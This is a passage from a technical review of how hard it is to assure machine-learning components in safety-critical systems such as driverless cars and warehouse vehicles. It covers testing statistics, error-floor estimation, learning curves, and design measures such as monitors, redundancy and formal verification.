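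Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more careful version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method takes the one that gives the least favourable answer. When there have been no failures, the worst distribution has just two points. The car either only just meets the engineering goal ε, with probability θ, or only just misses the claimed bound p. For small probabilities, the number of failure-free miles then comes to:

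n ≈ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

In the following table, the figures for 10% and 90% prior confidence come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two come from the formula. The claim in every row is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
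| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

If the team's prior confidence is 50%, the required mileage is almost the same as RAND's. At 95%, the team needs no test miles because it already believes something stronger than the claim. The prior belief takes the place of test miles, so a reviewer who doesn't share it will want more driving.

One source for the required 90% is experience with similar products. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a developer who has succeeded in all n past projects, and has no other information, may expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But success means a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and establishing that for just one of the eight would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles by the plain rule. Zhao and colleagues put more hope in surrounding the model with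 simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means.

Evidence about the model can also contribute. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examines small regions of the input space in which every input should get the same label. It estimates what share of each region the model gets wrong, then weights the regions by how often inputs fall in them during operation, which gives the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. The difficulty then lies in estimating the weights, which nobody knows well for something like city driving.

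Conservative inference never supports a bound stricter than the engineering goal, however long the car drives, because the stated belief gives no reason to trust one. It also requires many more miles when failures occur. If 43 fatal events occur during testing, the classical method needs about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the fatality rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. The conservative method needs 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

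The method is more practical for easier targets. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for restricted industrial or agricultural sites, with a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles and a goal ten times stricter. With strong prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the claim, a distance a farm's vehicles could cover in a season.

### Near misses

Collisions are rare, but near misses are much more common. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, can use data from these near misses. A team computes a threat measure for every encounter, such as the braking a car would need divided by the braking it has available. Above 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision. The team then keeps the encounters above some high threshold, fits a curve to how their frequency falls as the measure rises, and extends the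 curve to estimate how often the measure would reach 1.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, checked the method on a 250,000-kilometre field test and got reasonable estimates compared with one from crash statistics for rear-end collisions. This is encouraging because, by the plain rule, 250,000 kilometres without a collision would support a bound of only one collision in about 83,000 kilometres. But in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, the same researchers found that the choice of threat measure significantly affects the conclusions. The threshold must also be chosen, and *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) proposes a procedure for setting it and applies the method to field data from Volvo.

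Extreme value theory makes up for the missing test kilometres by assuming that collisions are a more extreme form of near-collisions. This is plausible for following another car too closely, but much less so for a network that doesn't detect a person at all, because the vehicle may then collide without any preceding close calls. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that software fails on particular combinations of events, perhaps with no rising stress beforehand, whereas a bridge fails when the load gets too high. Extreme value theory therefore suits the braking and distance-keeping part of a driving safety case better than the perception part.

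### Simulated miles

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If none of those miles had involved a death, then by the plain rule the 20 million road miles would support a bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The simulated miles, if they counted in full, would support a bound of 1/36 of the human rate.

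Simulated miles count in full only if the simulator reproduces real road conditions, including those nobody thought of. A team that is 90% sure of its simulator can't become 95% sure of the car by running more simulated miles. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long test series feasible, and that the doubt had shifted to the software that runs the tests and the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct.

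### When a test counts for less than one

The rule treats every test as independent, drawn from real operation and correctly marked. Machine-learning tests often fall short on all of these.

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes. If the warehouse network misses a person in one image, it will probably miss the same person in the next, so all 30,000 might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails given that the previous one failed. A simpler precaution when planning is to count each encounter with a person as one test, however many images it produces.

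In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) object to the single constant failure probability that many of these calculations use. If crouching people make up one encounter in a hundred in the warehouse, 30,000 failure-free encounters include only 300 of them, which supports a bound no tighter than 1 in 100 for that group. In a hall where they make up one encounter in ten, the vehicle could fail in 1 in 1,000 encounters, ten times a target of 1 in 10,000, and still be consistent with the test evidence. Herd and colleagues instead divide the operating domain into situations, estimate the failure rate in each, and combine the estimates with beliefs about how often each situation occurs. This can require many more tests. A team that wanted a bound of 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 situations would need 600,000.

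Judging test results is also difficult. Salako and Muhammad consider a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless, and somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to find out which. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log might record only the total of four failures. They find that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

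Doubts about the test data can make even a very good result insufficient. Suppose the target is 98% and a model passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. Some labels may be wrong, and the data may not represent real operation. Once the team discounts the result for these doubts, the lower bound on the model's success rate can fall below 98%.

One way to calculate the discount is Subjective Logic, which divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use it to judge whether a machine-learning function meets its safety requirements, and Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas. For r passes and s failures:

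belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The team multiplies belief and disbelief by its trust in the data, t, and adds the amount removed to the uncertainty. With t = 0.99, this discount lowers the start of the 95% interval for the pass rate from 99.4% to about 97.2%, because the 40,000 tests now count as only about 197. More testing barely helps, since even an unlimited number of tests would count as only 198. To keep the lower bound above 98%, the team would need a t of about 0.994. Because discounts multiply, that allows roughly 0.3% of doubt about the labels and 0.3% about how representative the data are.

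This method is harsh, because even if 1% of the 40,000 marks were wrong and every wrong mark hid a failure, the model would still have passed 98.5% of the tests and met the target. The two answers differ because the discount treats doubt about the data as ignorance of the result, while the simple count assumes that the number of wrong marks is known. Herd and Burton say that more empirical work is needed to show how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. These limits don't undermine their basic point that improving the quality of the data may strengthen the safety case more than collecting more of it.

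They also worked through the example of a network trained to recognise construction signs on a motorway. It found 470 of 480 signs, or 98%. Allowing for the small sample gives a cautious estimate of 95.6%, and allowing for errors in the network's own confidence scores lowers it to 94%. If the test images cover only 90% of the specified combinations of light, weather and road, the estimate drops to 70%.

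### What an update does to old evidence

All of this evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Developers regularly retrain machine-learning products, often because testing has found a weakness. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that a cautious assessor therefore needs a long failure-free run after each repair.

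Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence from an earlier version of a system still counts after a change. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is just enough to support the claim with 90% prior confidence. The team then replaces it with version B. If everyone is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no testing. At 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The same calculation applies when the developer moves an unchanged car to another city.

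B needs 170 million, although A needed only 69 million with no earlier driving record. The difference arises because the team had a strong belief that A met the engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief that B is no worse than A. An even better record for A can eventually make B's required distance rise again, because once A looks almost perfect, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether B is inferior.

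The time needed to gather this evidence depends on the size of the fleet. At the speed used in Kalra's figures, about 25 miles an hour around the clock, 100 cars cover 1.8 million miles a month and need more than ten months to make up for a 1% doubt. If the developer updates them every month, they never drive enough miles between updates. A fleet of 10,000 covers those ten months' mileage in about three days. The application and the technology are the same in both cases, so a forecast of assurability has to include the planned rate of updates and the number of machines in service.

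### A veto, but no guarantee

The calculation is most useful for ruling out a safety argument that relies on testing alone. Failures, correlated tests, wrong labels and updates normally increase the amount of evidence needed, so 3/p is close to the fewest tests such an argument can require. If the team can't run that many, it can drop the argument before starting work on it. It then has to relax the target or name the assumption that will replace the missing tests, which reviewers can start to debate years before there is a product.

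Even when the required amount of testing is feasible, the system may not pass. The warehouse operator can record 30,000 encounters in five months, but the vehicle must complete them all without a failure. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has a 22% chance of doing so. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. For a 95% chance, its failure rate must be almost 60 times lower than the target, or about one failure in 580,000 encounters.

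Passing the tests would still leave gaps in the specification. If nobody specified that the vehicle must stop for a person lying on the floor, the test series may contain no such person, or may count driving on as correct. A safety case also has to cover the brakes and the assumptions about the hall and the people who will work there, but the formula includes none of these. It also omits the network, the task and the training data, which largely determine whether one failure in 580,000 is achievable.

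## Can a model's performance be predicted from its data and task before training?

A warehouse team that needs a network that fails only about once in 580,000 encounters wants to know whether such a network is possible before it pays for data and training. Nobody can answer that directly, but some methods predict a model's average performance early. They differ in what the team must already have: a model type alone, a labelled sample, a series of small training runs, or a finished model trained by someone else.

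### Sample-complexity bounds

Learning theory can give a number of training examples that is guaranteed to be enough. Suppose that a model can take |H| different forms, one for each setting of its weights, and that at least one form makes no mistakes. Training then picks a form that fits all n examples. The danger is that it picks a bad one, with an error rate above ε, that fitted the examples by luck. Any single bad form fits n examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn), and there are at most |H| bad forms. To keep the total chance of a bad pick below δ, the team needs:

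n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

With only one possible form, ln|H| is zero, and at δ = 5% the formula gives the same 3/p as failure-free testing. Choosing among more forms increases ln|H| and so requires more examples, but the increase is modest for a simple model. For example, a table of 20 yes-or-no entries has 2²⁰ possible forms, so about 17,000 examples guarantee an error rate below one in a thousand with 95% confidence.

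For deep networks, the formula requires an impractical amount of data. A million weights of 32 bits each have 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, which makes ln|H| about 22 million. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) lists error rates as low as 0.16% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. To guarantee that rate for a network with a million weights, the formula requires about 14 billion images, more than 200,000 times as many as MNIST has.

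The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any task and for any setting that fits the data, including settings that only memorise the examples. Training seldom produces such settings, and photographs of digits are much more regular than the worst case. Tighter bounds usually rely on facts about the trained network, which a forecaster doesn't have before training. The formula also gives a number of examples that is sufficient but not necessary, so a team with fewer examples can't infer its chances from the shortfall.

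### The lowest achievable error

Some mistakes are unavoidable because the input doesn't settle the answer. If 70% of the blurred shapes that look a certain way are people and 30% are coat stands, the most accurate model labels them all as people and is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error rate is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

R* = E[ 1 − max p(y | x) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that input x has the label y, and the maximum is taken over the possible labels.

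Renggli and colleagues built a program, Snoopy, that estimates this rate from a labelled sample and reports whether a target accuracy is realistic. They had often seen developers expect high accuracy from data that was too noisy to allow it. Snoopy first turns each input into a list of features, using more than 15 methods, many of them networks that others have already trained. For every test item it finds the most similar training item, copies that item's label and counts how often the copy is wrong. If this nearest-neighbour error is r and there are C classes, a formula based on work by Cover and Hart gives an estimated floor:

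R̂ = r / ( 1 + √( 1 − C·r/(C − 1) ) )

With two classes and a nearest-neighbour error of 10%, the floor is about 5.3%. The floor is lower than the nearest-neighbour error because the copied label can be wrong when either of the two items has an unusual label, whereas the best model errs only when the test item does. Snoopy repeats the calculation for each set of features and keeps the lowest result. If that result is 5.3%, a target of 94% accuracy would be realistic and 98% would not.

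Nobody knows the lowest achievable error for a real dataset, so Renggli and colleagues added known amounts of label noise and checked that the estimates rose by about the right amount. They also used versions of two image collections in which human annotators had mislabelled between 9% and 40% of the images. Snoopy's estimates were better than those of the alternatives and stayed within the theoretical limits, although these limits were wide. On one of the collections, CIFAR-100, a full run took about 16 minutes. Adapting an existing network to the same images took almost 10 hours with just one of the 56 suggested combinations of settings.

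An "unrealistic" verdict can be wrong if the sample is too small or the features leave out something important. A "realistic" verdict can be wrong because the estimate is a lower bound and assumes unlimited data, though the experiments had no errors of this kind. Snoopy covers only classification, and the sample has to represent the task.

For safety work, Snoopy's resolution is a bigger problem. Among 10,000 test images, error rates of 0.01% and 0.03% mean one mistake and three, a difference that chance alone could explain. The warehouse team could use Snoopy to learn that its labels are too noisy for 99% accuracy, but not to confirm that 99.99% is possible. The team would also want to know what causes the error floor, because better labelling removes a floor caused by careless annotators, but the vehicle needs a different sensor if the camera can't distinguish a person from a coat stand.

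### Learning curves and scaling laws

A team with some data can train on part of it, then on more, and plot how the error falls. The usual assumption is a power law:

error(n) ≈ a·n^(−b) + c

The constant c is the part of the error that more data won't remove. Suppose a pilot model misjudges 8% of images after training on 1,000 examples and 4% after 10,000. If c is zero, the error halves with every tenfold increase in data and reaches 0.1% after about two billion examples. If c is 0.5%, the error stays above 0.5% however much data is added. The predicted errors at 100,000 examples are 2.0% and 2.1%, so even a pilot ten times larger would hardly distinguish the two cases.

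*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes how planners use learning curves to estimate how many examples to collect. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of these extrapolations varies in medicine, and that planners got better results when they added similar data from elsewhere. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) found, for a range of image tasks, that a power law can fit the curve well but still give a poor estimate of the data needed to reach a target. Using a tuned correction factor and collecting the data in several rounds both helped significantly, but a team that works in rounds gets part of its forecast only after the project has begun.

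Snoopy sets c to zero when it estimates how many more examples are needed. Renggli and colleagues trust this estimate only for short extrapolations, because any target looks reachable if the line is extended far enough. In one test with 50,000 training images, the estimate was another 84 million.

The curve may not have this shape. More data sometimes makes a model worse, and sometimes the gains speed up instead of tapering off. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that such behaviour is more common than researchers had thought. The cause can simply be the scale of the input values.

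Researchers who train language models use a similar formula, a scaling law, for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text. With p parameters and d units of training data:

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A small pilot with poorly chosen settings can therefore hide a real trend. They warn that even with good settings, small errors compound as the curve is extended.

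A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell as the loss improved, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Results on a test of common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another. A developer who needs a specific ability, such as recognising when a patient describes an emergency, can't assume that it will improve as the loss falls.

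### Matching abilities to demands

Many developers now start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. They can test this model before they build anything, but they want to know how it will do on tasks nobody has tested it on.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual the question is. A language model applied the written rating rules to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

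To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model on the demand ratings and the results of 15 language models. They compared it with predictors that used the question's text. They measured each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
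|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics of the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the predictor gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same prediction. The demand ratings are clearly better than that, and they hold up best on unfamiliar material, which matters most for a forecast. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the later version in *Nature*, gives about 88% accuracy for two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version, their AUROCs on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87 respectively, so the 88% may be an AUROC, which is not the percentage of predictions that are right.

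The approach assumes that the scales cover whatever makes the task hard. The current scales don't cover navigation, robotics or images, so they can't yet be used for the warehouse vehicle.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to jobs. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. The result is a score for comparing candidates, which they say is not a probability of success and does not replace a trial.

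The way the score combines abilities also matters for safety. If two equally important abilities have levels of 16 and 1, the ordinary average is 8.5, the geometric mean that Prunty and colleagues use is 4, and a weakest-link rule gives the lowest level, 1. Their formula allows all three. A vehicle that plans routes very well but sees badly should be scored with the weakest-link rule.

When the difficulty of each task is known, a model can also be tested on fewer tasks. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) used a coding agent's results on 25 of 500 programming tasks to estimate what share of the 500 it would solve. An adaptive procedure chose the 25 tasks. The estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to choose between two agents. The plain success rate on 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points.

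### Can the team get the data?

All of these methods assume that suitable data exist, or that somebody can collect them. That assumption deserves a judgement of its own.

Dangerous situations are often rare. If a condition occurs in a fraction q of encounters, a dataset of N encounters contains on average N × q examples of it, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−Nq). Suppose one warehouse encounter in 50,000 involves a person lying on the floor. A vehicle that has 200 encounters a day records 73,000 in a year. On average, about 1.5 of them involve a person on the floor, and there is a 23% chance that none do. To support a claim that the model misses at most one such person in a hundred, the team needs about 300 examples for testing alone, which would take one vehicle 205 years to record.

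The team could instead pay volunteers to lie on the floor and collect 300 examples within days. It would then have to argue that volunteers lie the way injured people do. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the same tradeoff for synthetic images, which reduce the risk of wrong labels but may not match the real environment. Staging also works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

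Disagreement among experts also limits how low an error rate a team can demonstrate. Suppose specialists split evenly on 5% of medical scans, and the team compares its model with one specialist's labels. However good the model is, it will appear to be wrong on half of those scans, or 2.5% of the total, so the team cannot use these labels to show an error rate below 1%. Later outcomes such as biopsies can settle some disputes, but patients sent home usually have no biopsy. Labelling errors also tend to concentrate in particular classes. In one relabelled image collection that Renggli and colleagues used, 9% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate ranged from 3% to 17% across classes. A team that knew only the average could badly misjudge the rate in the class that matters for safety.

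Access to data varies between developers. A hospital may be able to use twenty years of its own scans but not share them with a start-up, and a carmaker has little reason to give its crash recordings to a competitor. The same application can therefore be assurable for one developer and not for another. Public datasets help, and many people have already checked them for errors, but a developer still has to argue that the labels are sound and that the data resemble the conditions in which the system will be used.

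Data also go out of date. If the warehouse gets new racking twice a year, and the layout affects how people move, only about 36,500 encounters come from any one layout. Even with no failures, they support a bound of only about one failure in 12,000 encounters. Before starting, it is useful to compare how long the data will take to collect with how long the environment is likely to stay the same.

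### Verdicts that expire

A forecast that no model is good enough can quickly become outdated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

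The record is better for some short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. Todd also notes that most people correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. "Almost everyone" is therefore a little strong, but a safety project can easily take three years, and it would be unwise to assume that models won't improve in that time.

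How long a verdict of "infeasible" stays valid depends on the reason for it. If the reason is that models can't do the task, the verdict may be out of date within a year. Snoopy's verdicts can also go out of date, because it keeps the lowest of its estimates, so a new pretrained network can lower the result but never raise it. If the reason is that specialists disagree about the labels, or that the test would take 205 years, a better model won't change the verdict. A record of the verdict should therefore include its date and reason.

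Assurance methods don't seem to have advanced as fast as capability, although nobody tracks their progress with anything like a benchmark. The arithmetic of failure-free testing hasn't changed since 1993. Demand ratings are an advance, made possible by better language models that can do the rating. But they predict the performance of newer reasoning models less well. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models, so the test questions also have to get harder as models improve. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues still wrote that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict performance in real use.

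### From average accuracy to rare failures

Average accuracy depends mostly on common cases. If people lying on the floor make up one encounter in 50,000, a network that misses all of them loses only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. The coding-agent estimate is typically off by 3.2 points, which is 1,600 times as large. A learning curve has the same weakness, because overall error can fall smoothly while the network still misses everyone on the floor.

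Predicting whether a model will succeed on each input is closer to what a safety case needs, but this is also hard when failures are rare. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.84 might catch 70% of failures while raising a false alarm on 20% of the inputs that the model handles correctly. If the model fails once in 10,000 inputs, a million inputs contain 100 failures. The predictor would catch 70 of them, miss 30 and raise about 200,000 false alarms.

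Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. In the warehouse, a network might err on 2% of images, but only when the light falls below a certain level. The team could fit a light meter and have the vehicle stop whenever the light is too low. Another network might err on only 0.01% of images, but with no pattern anyone can find, so the team wouldn't know when to stop the vehicle.

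## How much does the answer depend on the design around the model?

A lane-keeping network is much easier to assure when a driver is watching the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses illustrative numbers to explain the methods behind BMW's first car that drives itself while the driver looks away. A simple limiter caps the steering force, because no driver could correct a violent swerve. A driver who is watching can correct the milder errors that remain, so one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 failure-free hours would demonstrate that rate.

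If nobody is watching, a mild error can also put the car into the next lane. If every such error caused a severe injury, it would take 20 million failure-free hours to show that the network matches the human benchmark in the same paper, which is 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per ten million hours.

Assurability is therefore a property of a design in a particular setting, not of "lane keeping" in general. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the entire system before analysing the hazards of its AI component. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also takes into account how a system uses its model.

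Four design changes can make an infeasible safety case feasible: adding a monitor with a fallback, adding redundant channels, narrowing the operating domain, and simplifying the model. Each replaces a claim about the model with a claim about something else, so it helps only if the new claim is easier to support.

### A monitor and a fallback

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands, and a runtime monitor catches 99% of these failures and triggers a fallback. The system then fails once in 100,000 demands:

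1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The 1/100 has to be the chance that the monitor misses a problem when the model has failed. Low sun, for example, might blind both the model's camera and the monitor's. If low sun causes one in ten of the model's failures, and the monitor misses all of these but catches 99% of the others, it misses 10.9% overall. The system then fails about once in 9,200 demands, about eleven times as often as simply multiplying the two failure rates would give.

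Demonstrating the 99% also takes a lot of testing. By the failure-free rule, the monitor must catch about 300 model failures in a row, and the model needs about 300,000 demands to produce that many. Testing the whole system against a target of one in 100,000 takes the same number. The monitor makes the system safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing unless the team can get the failures more easily, for instance by replaying those of earlier versions, or can show by other means that the monitor works. For example, a technician with a lamp could show in an afternoon that the warehouse's light meter works.

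Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe three types of monitor:

- An environment guard watches the conditions. A photocell can detect that the light is too poor for a drone to fly.
- A health guard looks for signs of trouble in the model, for instance by altering an input slightly and checking whether the answer changes.
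- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed.

The guards in the example don't use machine learning, because they need more assurance than the model does. However, simple guards miss some problems. A behaviour guard won't detect erratic jumps in a model's output as long as every value stays within the guard's limits.

The templates also contain a feasibility test that a team can apply early. The team must find a region of operation that is safe and useful, and describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the model. The monitor must then detect when the system leaves that region, and the fallback must act in time.

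The system must remain useful, which limits how often a monitor can raise false alarms. A monitor that raises one in 1% of the warehouse's 200 daily encounters causes two needless stops a day, which is tolerable. At 20%, it causes 40. Needless interventions can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason.

The fallback can fail for the same reason as the function it replaces. Werling and colleagues describe a car that responds to a steering failure by braking to a stop. If ice caused the steering failure, the brakes won't work well either.

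### Three channels and a vote

Redundancy could greatly reduce the amount of test data needed. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car has three pedestrian detectors, one using a camera, one using radar and one using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of them report a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the camera detector misses no one, the radar detector misses one person and the lidar detector misses two.

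For f failures in n trials, the failure probability is estimated as (f + 1)/(n + 2), which allows for the small sample. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails when at least two detectors miss the same person. If they fail independently, the probability of this is:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one failure in 91,000 encounters. A team that tested the whole car would need roughly 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the required data by a factor of 100. This is a constructed example, not a result from BMW's test programme.

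The calculated saving is even larger with a stricter target. In another example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the car must not fail to react more than once in two million encounters. Testing the whole car would take about two million trials. By the same formulas, three equally good and independent detectors would need about 2,450 failure-free trials, and all three could be tested in the same trials.

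This all assumes that the detectors fail independently. Suppose that a shared cause makes two detectors fail together in one encounter in 10,000. The vote in the pedestrian example then fails about ten times as often as calculated, but the 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case. To show by testing alone that such failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 encounters, which is more testing than the design was supposed to save.

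Werling and colleagues assume independent failures only for a first analysis. They note that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. Different sensor types and separate training data for each channel make shared failures less likely but don't eliminate them. The full method therefore estimates each detector's performance separately for each kind of scenario, and uses a network of probabilities to represent factors that affect several parts of the system. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance.

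This deals only with shared causes that somebody has thought of. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that dependence from other causes is hard to estimate because failures are rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, go further, arguing that nobody can validate the independence of failures at all. A forecaster should treat the calculated saving as an upper limit and, before anyone builds the channels, ask what evidence of independence the team expects to have.

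### A smaller operating domain

BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 20 metres to stop from that speed and about 93 metres from 130 km/h, so the sensors need much less range at the lower speed. Werling and colleagues' illustrative product definition also excludes rain and construction sites.

A team can also remove a function or restrict it. In one example, automatic lane changes would require a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the developers drop the feature. When a simulation of the partly blocked lane shows a risk more than seven times the budget for the entire system, the developers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. They reject a lower top speed because drivers could then use the system much less often.

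If the domain is restricted, the safety case must also show that the system stays within it. Suppose a car is restricted to dry weather, but it rains during 10% of driving hours, the car's rain sensor detects 99% of that rain, and the car's failure rate is 1,000 times higher in the wet. The undetected rain makes up only 0.1% of all hours, but it causes about as many failures as all the dry driving, so it roughly doubles the failure rate.

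The car also has to leave the domain safely. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the example system stops in its lane. Stopping is reasonable in a jam but much more dangerous once traffic is moving again, so the car must detect the end of the jam early.

Werling and colleagues say that changing the product definition usually reduces risk more than any other measure. They add that if the acceptance criterion is to be safer than human drivers, restricting the car to a domain where people have fewer serious accidents makes the target stricter. A developer who restricts a car to slow traffic should therefore recalculate the benchmark before assuming that the restriction makes the criterion easier to meet.

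### A simpler model

Burton lists a lack of explainability among the factors that make safety measures less effective, because it makes a model's outputs harder to correct and the causes of its failures harder to find. A simpler model can help with both. The warehouse team could replace its network with a laser scanner and one rule: stop if anything is within two metres. If the beam runs 40 centimetres above the floor, an engineer can see from the drawing that it will pass over a person lying down. The team would then know about this triggering condition without waiting for a one-in-50,000 encounter to reveal it.

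The new claims are that the simpler model performs well enough, as a simpler model did for chassis control, and that its inspectors would recognise a dangerous rule. The scanner also stops the vehicle for boxes and hanging plastic sheets, which may make the vehicle too slow to be worth buying.

A simple model is less helpful when its inputs have no individual meaning. An engineer could read every line of a decision rule based on the brightness of single pixels and still not know what it classifies as a person. Interpretable models are therefore most promising for tasks with a few measured quantities, such as speed, pressure or distance.

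### What formal verification can prove

The same kind of task also suits formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated region, whereas testing checks individual inputs. The team supplies the network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A tool then proves that the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

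Many networks consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero. Each neuron is therefore either off or on, and once the tool has fixed the state of every neuron, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states for the tool to check, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) aims to reduce this exponential growth.

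Tools avoid much of the search by calculating ranges. If a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b) and a and b lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. The tools pass such ranges from layer to layer. If the final range meets the output condition, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide, the tools divide the problem, for instance by splitting the input region in half, and try again on each part.

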